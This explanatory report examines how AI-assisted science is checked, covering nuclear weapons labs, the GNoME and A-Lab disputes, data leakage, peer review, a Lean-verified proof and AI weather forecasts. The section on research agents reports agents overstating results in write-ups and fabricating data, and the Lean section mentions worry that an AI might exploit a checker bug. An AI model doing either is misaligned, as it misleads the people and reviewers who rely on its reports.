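Tiffany Clendenin, who manages Terrier, told Bartman that it would be better to have people catalogue the documents, but that one person would need about 2,000 years. Checking a random sample is more realistic. If checking a document takes as long as cataloguing it, one person could check 1 percent of them in 20 years, and a team of ten could do it in two. The team could then estimate how often the index is wrong.

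Terrier is also an example of AI preserving expertise. Jennifer Roos, its technical lead, points out that most of the people who created the records have left. Without a tool like this, a newcomer might never learn of a useful report unless an older colleague remembered it.

A reader who finds a record also has to know how far to trust it. Terrier could retrieve the notes of the Los Alamos retiree who annotated old test data, but not the cautions that other scientists never wrote down. Even an accurate search result could mislead a reader. A search would have found the outdated requirement that NNSA tried to meet when it refurbished the B61 bomb, and a reader who did not know the requirement's history might still have followed it.

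### A language model for weapons scientists

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, the briefcases held the weights of o3, the numbers that define the trained model. This reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three weapons laboratories share. Scientists use o3 from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT.

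Officials said the laboratories would use Venado to study how plutonium ages, and AI more generally to analyse measurements and plan experiments. Scientists can check an AI's code by running it and its algebra by repeating it, but an explanation of how plutonium behaves is harder to check because the decisive experiments are rare. In September 2025, Los Alamos used its proton accelerator to film the response of a plutonium sample, the first such experiment at that facility since 2007. The scientist Anna Llobet had been working on the series of experiments since 2016, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine. An AI could propose many explanations in the time it takes to prepare one such test.

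Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". His remark is evidence of heavy demand, but not of lost skills. Grider also hopes the laboratory can "get out of the code business". If that includes the weapons codes, people could still read and test them, but designers might no longer have colleagues who know a code well enough to explain a doubtful result.

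The same article points out that AI can do routine work that junior scientists used to learn from. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said the laboratory needs to be "intentional about how we train the next generation", but he did not describe a plan.

### Faster versions of the simulation codes

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model that imitates a slower simulation code. Scientists run the code with many settings, such as the properties of a material, and train the model on the results. The model can then quickly estimate what the code would calculate for other settings.

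According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, surrogate models are greatly speeding up the simulations behind stockpile stewardship. The work includes digital twins, computer models of existing weapons that scientists use to predict ageing and possible performance problems. This speed benefits safety because scientists can examine many more ways a part might deteriorate.

Scientists can check a surrogate by running the full code on some of the same settings. This is a strong check, but only if the sample includes settings where the surrogate fails. If the surrogate is badly wrong for one setting in a thousand, a comparison at 1,000 randomly chosen settings would miss the problem about 37 percent of the time (0.999 to the thousandth power). Scientists can improve their chances by choosing more settings close to the point where a weapon would stop working as designed, but they have to know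 roughly where that point is.

Even a surrogate that agrees perfectly with the code will reproduce any mistake the code makes about an aged weapon. Scientists therefore have to allow for two errors, the surrogate's error in matching the code and the code's error in describing the weapon. In the earlier example, a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 10 gave a ratio of 3. If the surrogate could be off by another 5 and scientists add the two uncertainties, the ratio falls to 2.

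### Drafting safety documents

Before a high-hazard nuclear facility operates, its staff must work out what could go wrong and which protections would prevent or limit an accident. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* proposes that AI interpret the safety requirements, automate the analysis and documentation, and continuously generate work plans. The department hopes to cut planning and documentation time by more than half. It also wants tests for the AI's output and a complete log of what the AI and its users do.

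It is unclear whether Livermore staff already draft safety documents this way, since the laboratory's public overview of its AI work does not mention the practice. Elsewhere in the department, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu et al., 2026) describes a case study of AI-generated nuclear safety documents at Idaho National Laboratory.

An example from the civil nuclear industry gives a better idea of how fast AI can work. Everstar's AI tool turned preliminary safety documents into a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The Department of Energy said a team would normally take four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter found it consistent with expectations for a first version. At ten minutes a page, a careful review would take about 35 hours,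 so the tool could save a lot of time even if someone checked every page.

But the AI started from documents that already described the safety case, so the demonstration shows that it can reorganise such material. It is much weaker evidence that the AI can find a hazard nobody has described. Writing the document can also be a check, because people who spend weeks on it may notice that two records conflict or that a drawing no longer matches the building. A reviewer who sees only the finished text may miss what it leaves out.

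Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, also at Idaho, warn that ordinary language models may write statements that the applicant's own documents do not support. They propose a system that first retrieves the relevant evidence and treats it as the authority, so that reviewers can trace each statement to a source. This should make invented claims easier to catch, but it would help less when the records themselves omit a hazard.

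The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* proposes banning generative AI from civil nuclear permitting, on the grounds that even tiny errors could have catastrophic consequences. People also make errors in permitting documents, so the case for a ban would be stronger with evidence that, after review, AI-assisted drafts contain more serious mistakes than those written without AI.

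### Plans for the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy published its first list of 26 Genesis challenges in February 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). Seven of them focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

| Challenge | What AI would take in | What it would produce |
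|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Sensor readings, simulations and intelligence reports | Risk estimates during a nuclear emergency |
| Historic records | Old notes, drawings and photographs | Searchable data ready for simulations |
| Experiments | Live measurements and simulations | Schedules, and adjustments during an experiment |
| Design and production | Design and factory data | Designs that suit the factories |
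| Nonproliferation | Satellite images, sensor readings and government data | Alerts and evidence for analysts |
| Facility safety | Safety rules and facility records | Safety analyses and work plans |
| Forensics | Nuclear samples and debris | The likely origin of the material |

Some of these tools would be fairly easy to test in advance. For example, analysts could give the forensic system samples whose origin they already know. The risk in the plan for historic records is less obvious. AI would infer three-dimensional shapes from old papers and prepare them for simulation. Someone can compare an inferred shape with the original drawing, but a scientist who receives only the finished dataset might mistake an inferred shape for a measured one.

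Other plans would produce less ground truth. The Department of Energy expects AI to cut the number of costly physical tests that its experimental facilities need. In its later, revised list, *Genesis Mission*, the department also hopes that AI monitoring of materials during production will greatly reduce the need for extensive testing before use. Scientists may learn as much from fewer tests if AI helps them choose more informative ones, but if its predictions replace the tests, they will have fewer chances to discover that the predictions are wrong.

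The plans for certification are the most consequential. The first list includes an "AI-integrated Certification Environment" that would replace document-based processes with decisions based on models. The revised list adds the challenge of designing weapon components and whole systems, both conventional and nuclear. AI would automate or speed up much of the design, simulation, testing and certification, cutting development from years to months. Designers, physicists and engineers would monitor and steer the process.

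AI would also sort the results and direct experts to the most important ones. This could make good use of scarce experts, but their judgment would depend partly on what the AI showed them. Suppose it sets aside 950 results as unimportant, and 10 of those contain a sign of trouble. An expert who checked 50 of the 950 at random would have only about a 42 percent chance of seeing any of the 10.

An ordinary experiment might reveal a design error, as it could with Aires Tide, but it might not reveal an error in predicting how a weapon would perform in a nuclear explosion. The public doesn't know how much AI-assisted evidence already goes into the laboratories' yearly assessment of the stockpile.

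### Who answers for the result

Officials say people will remain in charge. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said of Aires Tide that the agency was keeping "human judgment firmly at the center". Livermore's director, Kim Budil, promises to deploy AI tools responsibly and securely. The revised Genesis list would keep "weapon professionals responsible for high-consequence technical judgment", and the first list includes human approval steps and logs for several systems.

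These commitments specify who is accountable more clearly than how that person will find an error. Even if a log proves that a named engineer approved an analysis at a certain time, the engineer may not have understood it or had enough time to read it.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory and criticises its weapons work, wants the promises to be more specific. It asks for rules on when staff may not use AI, independent checks, a record of uncertainty, and accountability when an AI-assisted recommendation is wrong. It worries that a tool might rely on outdated records or summarise a requirement incorrectly, leaving workers without the right protection. The group reports no case of this happening, but its requests are reasonable for facilities that handle radioactive material and explosives.

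Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on international security, told Scientific American that AI is "just another way of doing computers" and could be useful throughout weapons work. He also warned that many people treat it as an oracle, particularly when they use it to evaluate possible attacks. The laboratories' staff seem less likely to make that mistake because they have long worked with imperfect codes. Alex Scheinker, a Los Alamos physicist who uses AI to run the particle accelerator there, told Vox that he doesn't like to think of AI as magic.

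Outsiders have little way to judge how well the checking works. Livermore announced in July 2026 that it would lead ten Genesis projects, but Tri-Valley CAREs notes that the laboratory did not disclose each project's funding or facilities. Livermore, Los Alamos and the department did not respond to Scientific American's requests for comment. Much of the work has to remain secret, but the laboratories could publish some results. Los Alamos could, for example, test Terrier on unclassified documents and report how often it misses a relevant one.

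## How well is AI-assisted research being checked?

Most of the checking done in weapons laboratories is secret. Scientists in other fields publish much more of their work, so outsiders can find errors that reviewers missed. In a well-documented example from materials science, two prominent AI projects appeared in the journal Nature on 29 November 2023, and within five months specialists had published detailed criticisms of both.

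### New crystals, or old ones rearranged?

GNoME is an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts which crystals would be stable and which would break down into other compounds. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), both materials chemists with decades of experience, examined 250 entries in a public sample of GNoME's results and another ten drawn at random from the full set of almost 385,000 stable structures. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, they reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, believable and useful.

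Their main objection was that many of the crystals were too orderly. Chemically similar metals usually share positions in a crystal at random. The calculations behind GNoME gave each metal its own positions, because they modelled small blocks of atoms at absolute zero, without the heat that favours mixing. A known disordered compound could therefore appear in the database as a new, ordered one.

One of the ten random entries had the formula Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Cheetham and Seshadri knew that hafnium (Hf) and zirconium (Zr) are among the most similar elements, so they would almost certainly mix, and that niobium (Nb) would probably mix with them. Counted as one metal, the three have 16 atoms for every eight of iridium and four of nitrogen, a ratio of 4:2:1. The chemists searched for compounds of zirconium, iridium and nitrogen and found Zr₄Ir₂N, which has the same ratio. They also noticed that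 an angle of 59.7 degrees in the prediction was almost 60, which meant the shapes of the two crystals agreed. Someone without their background could have searched for the original formula, found nothing and concluded that the compound was new.

The chemists matched all ten entries to known structures in this way, although some of the matches contained different elements, so a few of the predicted compounds may be new in a modest sense. Ten entries are too few for a reliable error rate, but the chemists also compared the symmetry of GNoME's entire set with that of known crystals. The four most common symmetry types in the set account for about a third of it, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one such type is among the 24 most common, with about 1 percent of structures. About 11 percent of GNoME's set contains highly radioactive elements such as actinium and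 plutonium, which makes most practical uses unlikely.

Inspecting every entry in the stable set by hand is impractical. At ten minutes per entry, it would take one person about 32 years of full-time work.

### The robot laboratory

The other project was A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley that Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Robots mixed and heated powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Software compared the resulting pattern with the one expected from the predicted crystal to determine whether the attempt had worked, and changed the recipe if it had not. The team reported that in 17 days A-Lab made 41 new materials out of 58 it attempted.

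Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the materials was new. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 products that the original team had classed as full successes. Two of the 36 had needed human help.

| Problem | Products affected | How a checker could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted crystal fits the measurements very poorly | 18 | Look for strong X-ray peaks it does not explain |
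| The structure used in the analysis differs from the predicted one | 8 | Compare the two structure files |
| Nothing shows that similar atoms are in order | 24 | Know that a disordered version exists |
| Someone had already reported the compound | 3 | Search the crystal database |

Mg₃NiO₄ had two of these problems. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacked that peak. Leeman and colleagues also knew that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the spacing of the atoms shrinks steadily as the share of nickel rises. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) wide in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in A-Lab's product. That puts the nickel share at about (4.214 − 4.203) ÷ (4.214 − 4.172), or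 26 percent, close to the 25 percent in the recipe. A-Lab had most likely made an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for years.

Five other products belonged to the same family as the pigment Naples yellow. Disordered versions of all five had been in the scientific literature since the 1980s.

The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim that their interpretations are final. For several of the pigment-like compounds, X-rays could hardly have shown whether the atoms were ordered as predicted, because the elements involved scatter X-rays almost identically. The predicted ordering might exist, but A-Lab had no evidence for it.

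### What the corrections settled

The A-Lab team partly agreed. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said that by "novel" they meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes, leaving four inconclusive.

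The correction does not fully resolve the dispute, because it counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different material that chemists usually already knew. The claim to have discovered dozens of new materials no longer holds, but the claim that the robots usually made something close to the target largely does.

GNoME's record has improved over time. Aykol (2024), of Google DeepMind, counted 736 of its crystals that chemists had already made, and described new chlorides that researchers had made with help from its predictions. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found 17 GNoME structures among recently made compounds. These matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody has tried to make most of its other predictions.

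A test published in November 2026 comes closer to measuring a success rate, though it covered predictions from three public databases rather than GNoME. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds listed as stable or nearly stable. Eight formed a predicted structure, but three of those were already known. Even this careful team found the earlier reports only in a later, more thorough literature search, because the databases had not marked all known compounds as known.

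They also found three simple criteria that could improve the odds of making a compound. Eleven of the 34 compounds were clearly stable according to one database, unlikely to be disordered, and free of vibrations that would pull the structure apart. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The criteria came from these same results, so they may do less well on new compounds. Knowing a particular chemical family well can also help. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite chemists who kept to one well-understood family and made 15 of the 16 compounds they attempted.

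The mistake about disorder recurred after the controversy. In a laboratory demonstration of a later AI system, MatterGen, researchers made a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that the system had proposed. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes a reanalysis that identified the product as a member of a known disordered family. Chemists had first made the compound in 1971, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) cites predictions that most of GNoME's crystals are also prone to disorder.

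Software can now do part of the specialists' job. Song, Law and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, had AI agents propose and test two million rules for telling plausible crystals from implausible ones, and eight survived. One limits how many distinct kinds of position a crystal may have, which flags the artificial ordering that Cheetham and Seshadri had already noticed in GNoME's crystals. Together, the eight rules caught 88 percent of structures that the researchers had deliberately damaged, but they also rejected 17 percent of real crystals.

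Nature's reviewers had approved both 2023 papers, and the A-Lab team included leading materials scientists. The critics were crystal specialists who thought to ask whether a supposedly new compound was already known. The episode is strong evidence that such specialists are valuable, but it does not suggest that their skills were fading.

### When the test answers leak

Researchers in many other fields have made a different mistake with AI, called data leakage. To find out how well a machine-learning model works, they train it on some of their data and test it on the rest. Leakage occurs when information about the test data gets into the training, which makes the model appear better than it is. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares leakage to giving away the answers before an exam.

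Suppose a model correctly diagnoses every patient whose scans were in its training data and 60 percent of new patients. If 40 percent of the test patients also appear in the training data, the model will score 76 percent on the test (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60). In a hospital where every patient is new, it will diagnose 60 percent of them correctly.

Duplicate patients are fairly easy to find, but other leaks are visible only to someone who knows the subject. A model that predicts who has high blood pressure may look excellent if its data include prescriptions, because doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs to people they have already diagnosed. A programmer who didn't know this could read all the code without noticing the problem.

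Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews by researchers who had looked for leakage in their own fields. The reviews found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. No newer total seems to exist, but evidence from single fields has continued to appear. *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper on software that searches scientific code for mistakes such as leakage, cites a 2025 analysis of brain-imaging research in which 45 percent of the studies had procedures consistent with leakage.

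The total has risen partly because more people have looked, so the rise isn't evidence that the problem is getting worse. The total also can't be used to estimate an error rate for AI-assisted science as a whole, because people tend to search where they expect to find problems. A paper with leakage can still reach a correct conclusion, but leakage sometimes does serious harm. AI Snake Oil describes a cancer paper, published in Nature in 2020, that other researchers had cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leak.

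Leakage often gets past reviewers, however well trained, because they never see the part of the work that contains it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that peer review does not normally cover code, and that many researchers do not share theirs. Researchers had promised to share data and code for 1,800 biomedical papers, but did not do so for 93 percent of them. Noble (2026) adds in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* that reviewers cannot reproduce the AI models in the papers they review, so they have to trust the authors' descriptions.

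Each field has also had to learn about leakage for itself. Medical researchers who know not to split one patient's scans between the training and test data may never meet the ecologists or political scientists who are making a similar mistake.

### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists who use AI also produce more work for others to check. Bisht and colleagues report that Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, and receive almost five times as many citations. But across science, AI use was associated with a 4.6 percent narrower range of research topics and 22 percent less engagement by scientists with one another's work.

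The threefold difference does not mean that AI tripled anyone's output, because ambitious scientists with large teams and good funding probably adopt new tools sooner and would publish more anyway. Given how many papers it covers, the study must also go back well before modern chatbots, so much of the AI in it is older machine learning. Using a language model to write and analyse may change a scientist's habits in different ways.

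Bisht and colleagues argue that research narrows because AI draws people towards problems with plenty of data and an easily measured goal. For example, a battery researcher can ask a model to maximise how well a material conducts, but has less data on how easily a factory could make it. This is plausible, though a narrowing of less than 5 percent is modest, and it could even help with checking if more people know each topic well. The fall in engagement is more worrying because scientists find many mistakes when they try to build on someone else's result. If fewer people do that, errors may last longer.

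### Do scientists only think they understand?

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists could produce more while understanding less. Psychology studies have found that people overestimate how well they understand something when they have easy access to others' knowledge of it. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who rely on AI may do the same in three ways. They may think they can explain a phenomenon because a model predicts it well. They may believe they are considering every reasonable hypothesis when they are limited to those that AI can test. They may also treat the AI as objective, forgetting that its data and design reflect particular people's choices.

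If Messeri and Crockett are right, more careful reviewers will not be enough, because reviewers who share the authors' tools and assumptions will find the same things convincing. Noble adds that because researchers cannot see how a model reached its answer, they more easily accept a wrong one that matches what they hoped to find.

Accurate predictions are a poor safeguard against mistaken theories. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of astronomy that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Whenever a planet was not where the theory predicted, astronomers added another small circle to its path, and their predictions became very accurate. Nobody could have discovered the mistake from the accuracy of the predictions alone.

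The argument that scientists have always depended on things they did not fully understand applies better to AI tools that give reasons than to those that don't. Few biologists could build the microscope they use, and no single person at Los Alamos understood every part of a nuclear test. But a biologist can ask someone who understands microscopes, while nobody can fully explain how a large AI model arrives at a prediction. The rules that Song and colleagues' agents found do give reasons, since each rejection comes with the physical principle that the crystal breaks.

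Another reply is that AI may broaden science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, suggests that AI agents could help small teams pursue creative ideas and help scientists work outside their own field. Newer systems may broaden science in these ways even if the older ones in Hao and colleagues' data narrowed it.

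Messeri and Crockett's case is weakest in its lack of direct evidence that scientists who use AI overestimate their understanding more than other scientists do. Hao and colleagues' results are consistent with the argument but don't test it, because they measured numbers of papers and topics rather than how well scientists understood their results. In a direct test, researchers would ask scientists how well they understand a result, have them predict what would happen under changed conditions, and compare those who had relied on AI with those who had not.

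### AI agents that do the research

The newest AI systems can run much of a research project themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked two of them to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised, which the systems had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 percent. The systems' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

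Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it knew how much the human method had achieved. Someone who asked an agent for a new method would have no such figure for comparison. They could still rerun the experiments, but a reader who had only the write-up would probably overestimate how well the method worked.

Agents could make checking easier by reporting when they are unsure. Emami and colleagues gave an agent ten research tasks and a way to ask the user questions. Even when encouraged to ask, it asked only one question in total. When something important was missing, it tended to make an assumption and carry on, so a reviewer would have had to find the assumptions without its help. The researchers also saw fabricated data or results. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed, so current agents may behave better.

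### Ideas come faster than tests

Google DeepMind's essay concludes that the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening in most disciplines, because AI makes ideas easy to produce while laboratory work remains slow. Cells take time to grow, and many scientists already struggle to get enough time at the facilities they need. The people interviewed work for a company that develops research agents, so they have more reason to stress how many good ideas the agents will produce than to exaggerate the agents' mistakes. One of them, Vivek Natarajan, says that a single invented claim on page 10 can make an agent's whole report worthless. The essay acknowledges that catching such errors can take a scientist with deep expertise.

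Two of its examples concern Co-Scientist, the company's agent for generating hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés gave it a puzzle about how certain bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Within two days it returned five explanations. The first on the list was the answer that his team had spent most of a decade establishing and had not yet published, so he recognised it as correct at once. Anyone without his team's results would have had five plausible explanations and years of work ahead to test them.

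In the other example, an expert's choices did worse than the AI's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two using his decades of expertise, and Co-Scientist chose three. When his laboratory tested them on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the AI's did. The sample is tiny, but if he had screened the AI's suggestions using only his own judgment, he might have discarded good ones. A laboratory that can run only a few tests needs experts to choose among the AI's ideas, and those experts may choose wrongly.

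### Too little time, or too little skill?

Reviewers were overloaded before AI began writing papers. Emami and colleagues report that submissions to two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, rose 10.4-fold between 2014 and 2024, and that the number of reviewers did not keep pace. That is about 26 percent a year for a decade, most of which came before ChatGPT's release. AI research has expanded unusually fast, so other fields will have seen smaller increases. But Noble writes that in many disciplines, too few scholars are now available to meet the demand for reviews.

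AI has added to reviewers' workload by making papers and grant applications quicker to write. Reviewers also used to treat clear, careful prose as a sign of careful work, but *Conjecture Machines* notes that this no longer distinguishes good applications from bad ones. Reviewers now have to study the substance of weak proposals that they could once have recognized from the writing. The UK's Medical Research Council has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants, which takes more of the experts' time.

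The clearest sign that reviewers are missing problems is that they have let through papers with invented references. According to Emami and colleagues, a search of papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 found 100 such references across 51 papers. ACL, a conference on language technology, flagged more than 100 accepted papers with the same problem in 2026. Looking up a reference takes no scientific training, so the reviewers who missed these either had too little time or were not in the habit of checking references. There is no reason to think that an earlier generation would have done better with the same workload.

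Evidence that reviewers have become less skilled is much weaker. Noble cites a study by Michael Gerlich in which people who often used AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. The study did not test scientists who review papers, and people who think less critically may use AI more. The Google DeepMind essay describes a risk that agents could leave new scientists without the judgment they need, but it gives no measurements. No study has found that today's peer reviewers catch fewer errors than their predecessors did, given the same time and information.

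Reviewers' lack of time could still erode their skill. Overworked reviewers have good reason to let an AI write their reviews, and according to the same essay, many do so secretly where the rules forbid it. If they stop reading papers closely, they will get less practice at finding mistakes. Journals would get no warning, because the reviews would still arrive and might even look more thorough.

Reviewers can miss the same error because they are overloaded or because they lack expertise, so a journal cannot identify which problem it has by counting missed errors. It could find out by planting known errors in test papers and asking reviewers to find them without AI, giving some the usual time and others as much as they wanted. If those with more time found most of the errors, the journal would need more reviewers or fewer papers. If they still missed them, it would have to check whether its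 reviewers had the right expertise. Repeating the test every few years with equally difficult papers would show whether reviewers' skill was declining.

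## Can proofs, experiments or other AIs replace expert checkers?

A shortage of skilled reviewers would do little harm if something else caught the errors they miss, and in mathematics a computer program now can. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average pattern. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A person reading one line a second would need more than two years of full-time work to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of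 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### How people checked a proof they could not read

A formal proof breaks an argument into small steps, each of which applies a basic rule of logic to something already established. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks these steps in the same way regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

Until recently, most mathematicians didn't write formal proofs because they took too much labour. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

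To certify Alpöge's proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities had to confirm four things. First, the formal statement of the hypothesis had to be right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the answer. Second, the code had to run without errors, which dozens of people confirmed. Third, the code had to prove that exact statement, which two independent tools confirmed. Fourth, several proof checkers written in different programming languages had to accept every step.

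The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

The extra checkers are there because a kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. In response to the worry, he wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes only that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

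Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before anyone could fully explain why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page draft from 22 November, still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Three days later, a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long appeared and also passed his checks. A person reading one line a minute could finish it in about eight months.

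This is a strong counterexample to the idea that checking work requires expertise in it. The people who ran these programs did not need to understand the new argument, and the programs gave more certainty than a team of number theorists would have after years of work.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Someone must still check that the formal statement matches what its writer meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk".

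Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an example of a theorem stated incorrectly in Lean, a proof checker. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", and the code would run. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false.

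That slip is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the writer accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a, then aⁿ alone would be bigger than cⁿ, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. Only someone who read the statement and knew what it should say would notice the mistake.

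The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to read because the necessary definitions are in a library that many people have examined. Other statements can be much harder to read. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to the blog Xena, the meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

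People can also misread what a proof covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean" might assume so. The release also shows the value of checking proofs in Lean, since three of the papers have been retracted because of a sign error and none of them had Lean code.

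Most empirical science has no such checker because a proof only establishes what follows from its premises. Unlike the premises people choose in mathematics, those in science are claims about the world and may be wrong. Lean could confirm that if the body removes half of a drug every six hours, a sixteenth is left after a day. It could not confirm the six-hour figure, which comes from blood samples, or that a patient with damaged kidneys clears the drug as quickly.

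Proof checkers can still take over parts of critical science that are pure deduction. They could confirm that a piece of algebra is right, or that a simulation code solves its equations to a stated accuracy. Scientists would then have more time to examine the premises.

### Forecasts that the weather corrects

Weather forecasters have perhaps the best substitute for expert checking outside mathematics, because they find out within days whether an AI model's forecast was right. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model trained on decades of past weather into regular use alongside its physics-based model. Forecasters can compare the AI model's predictions with measurements from thousands of places and with the physics-based model's predictions for the same day.

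This works because the outcomes arrive quickly, they cost little to measure since weather services already do so, and there are many of them. The number matters because confirming a low failure rate takes many cases. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when p = 3/n. Someone who checks n cases and finds no failures can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

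A weather service that scores daily forecasts at 1,000 stations collects 3,000 comparisons in three days. Collecting 3,000 independent ones would take longer because nearby stations share the same weather, but probably not years. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so collecting 3,000 comparisons for an AI that assesses them would take about 60 years. The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, which would be too few even if they had all been of one weapon.

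Daily scores can also hide a weakness. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one version of an AI weather model on all the available data and another on the same data without strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). The two were about equally accurate on global weather overall, but the second could not accurately forecast the most powerful cyclones. A forecaster who looked only at the overall scores would have had no reason to prefer either version, and would have discovered the difference only when a powerful cyclone occurred.

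The missing cyclones were an artificial gap in the training data, and real models train on past storms. But the same problem arises with any event more extreme than those on record. Someone who understands the weather has to judge in advance whether the coming situation resembles those in which the model scored well.

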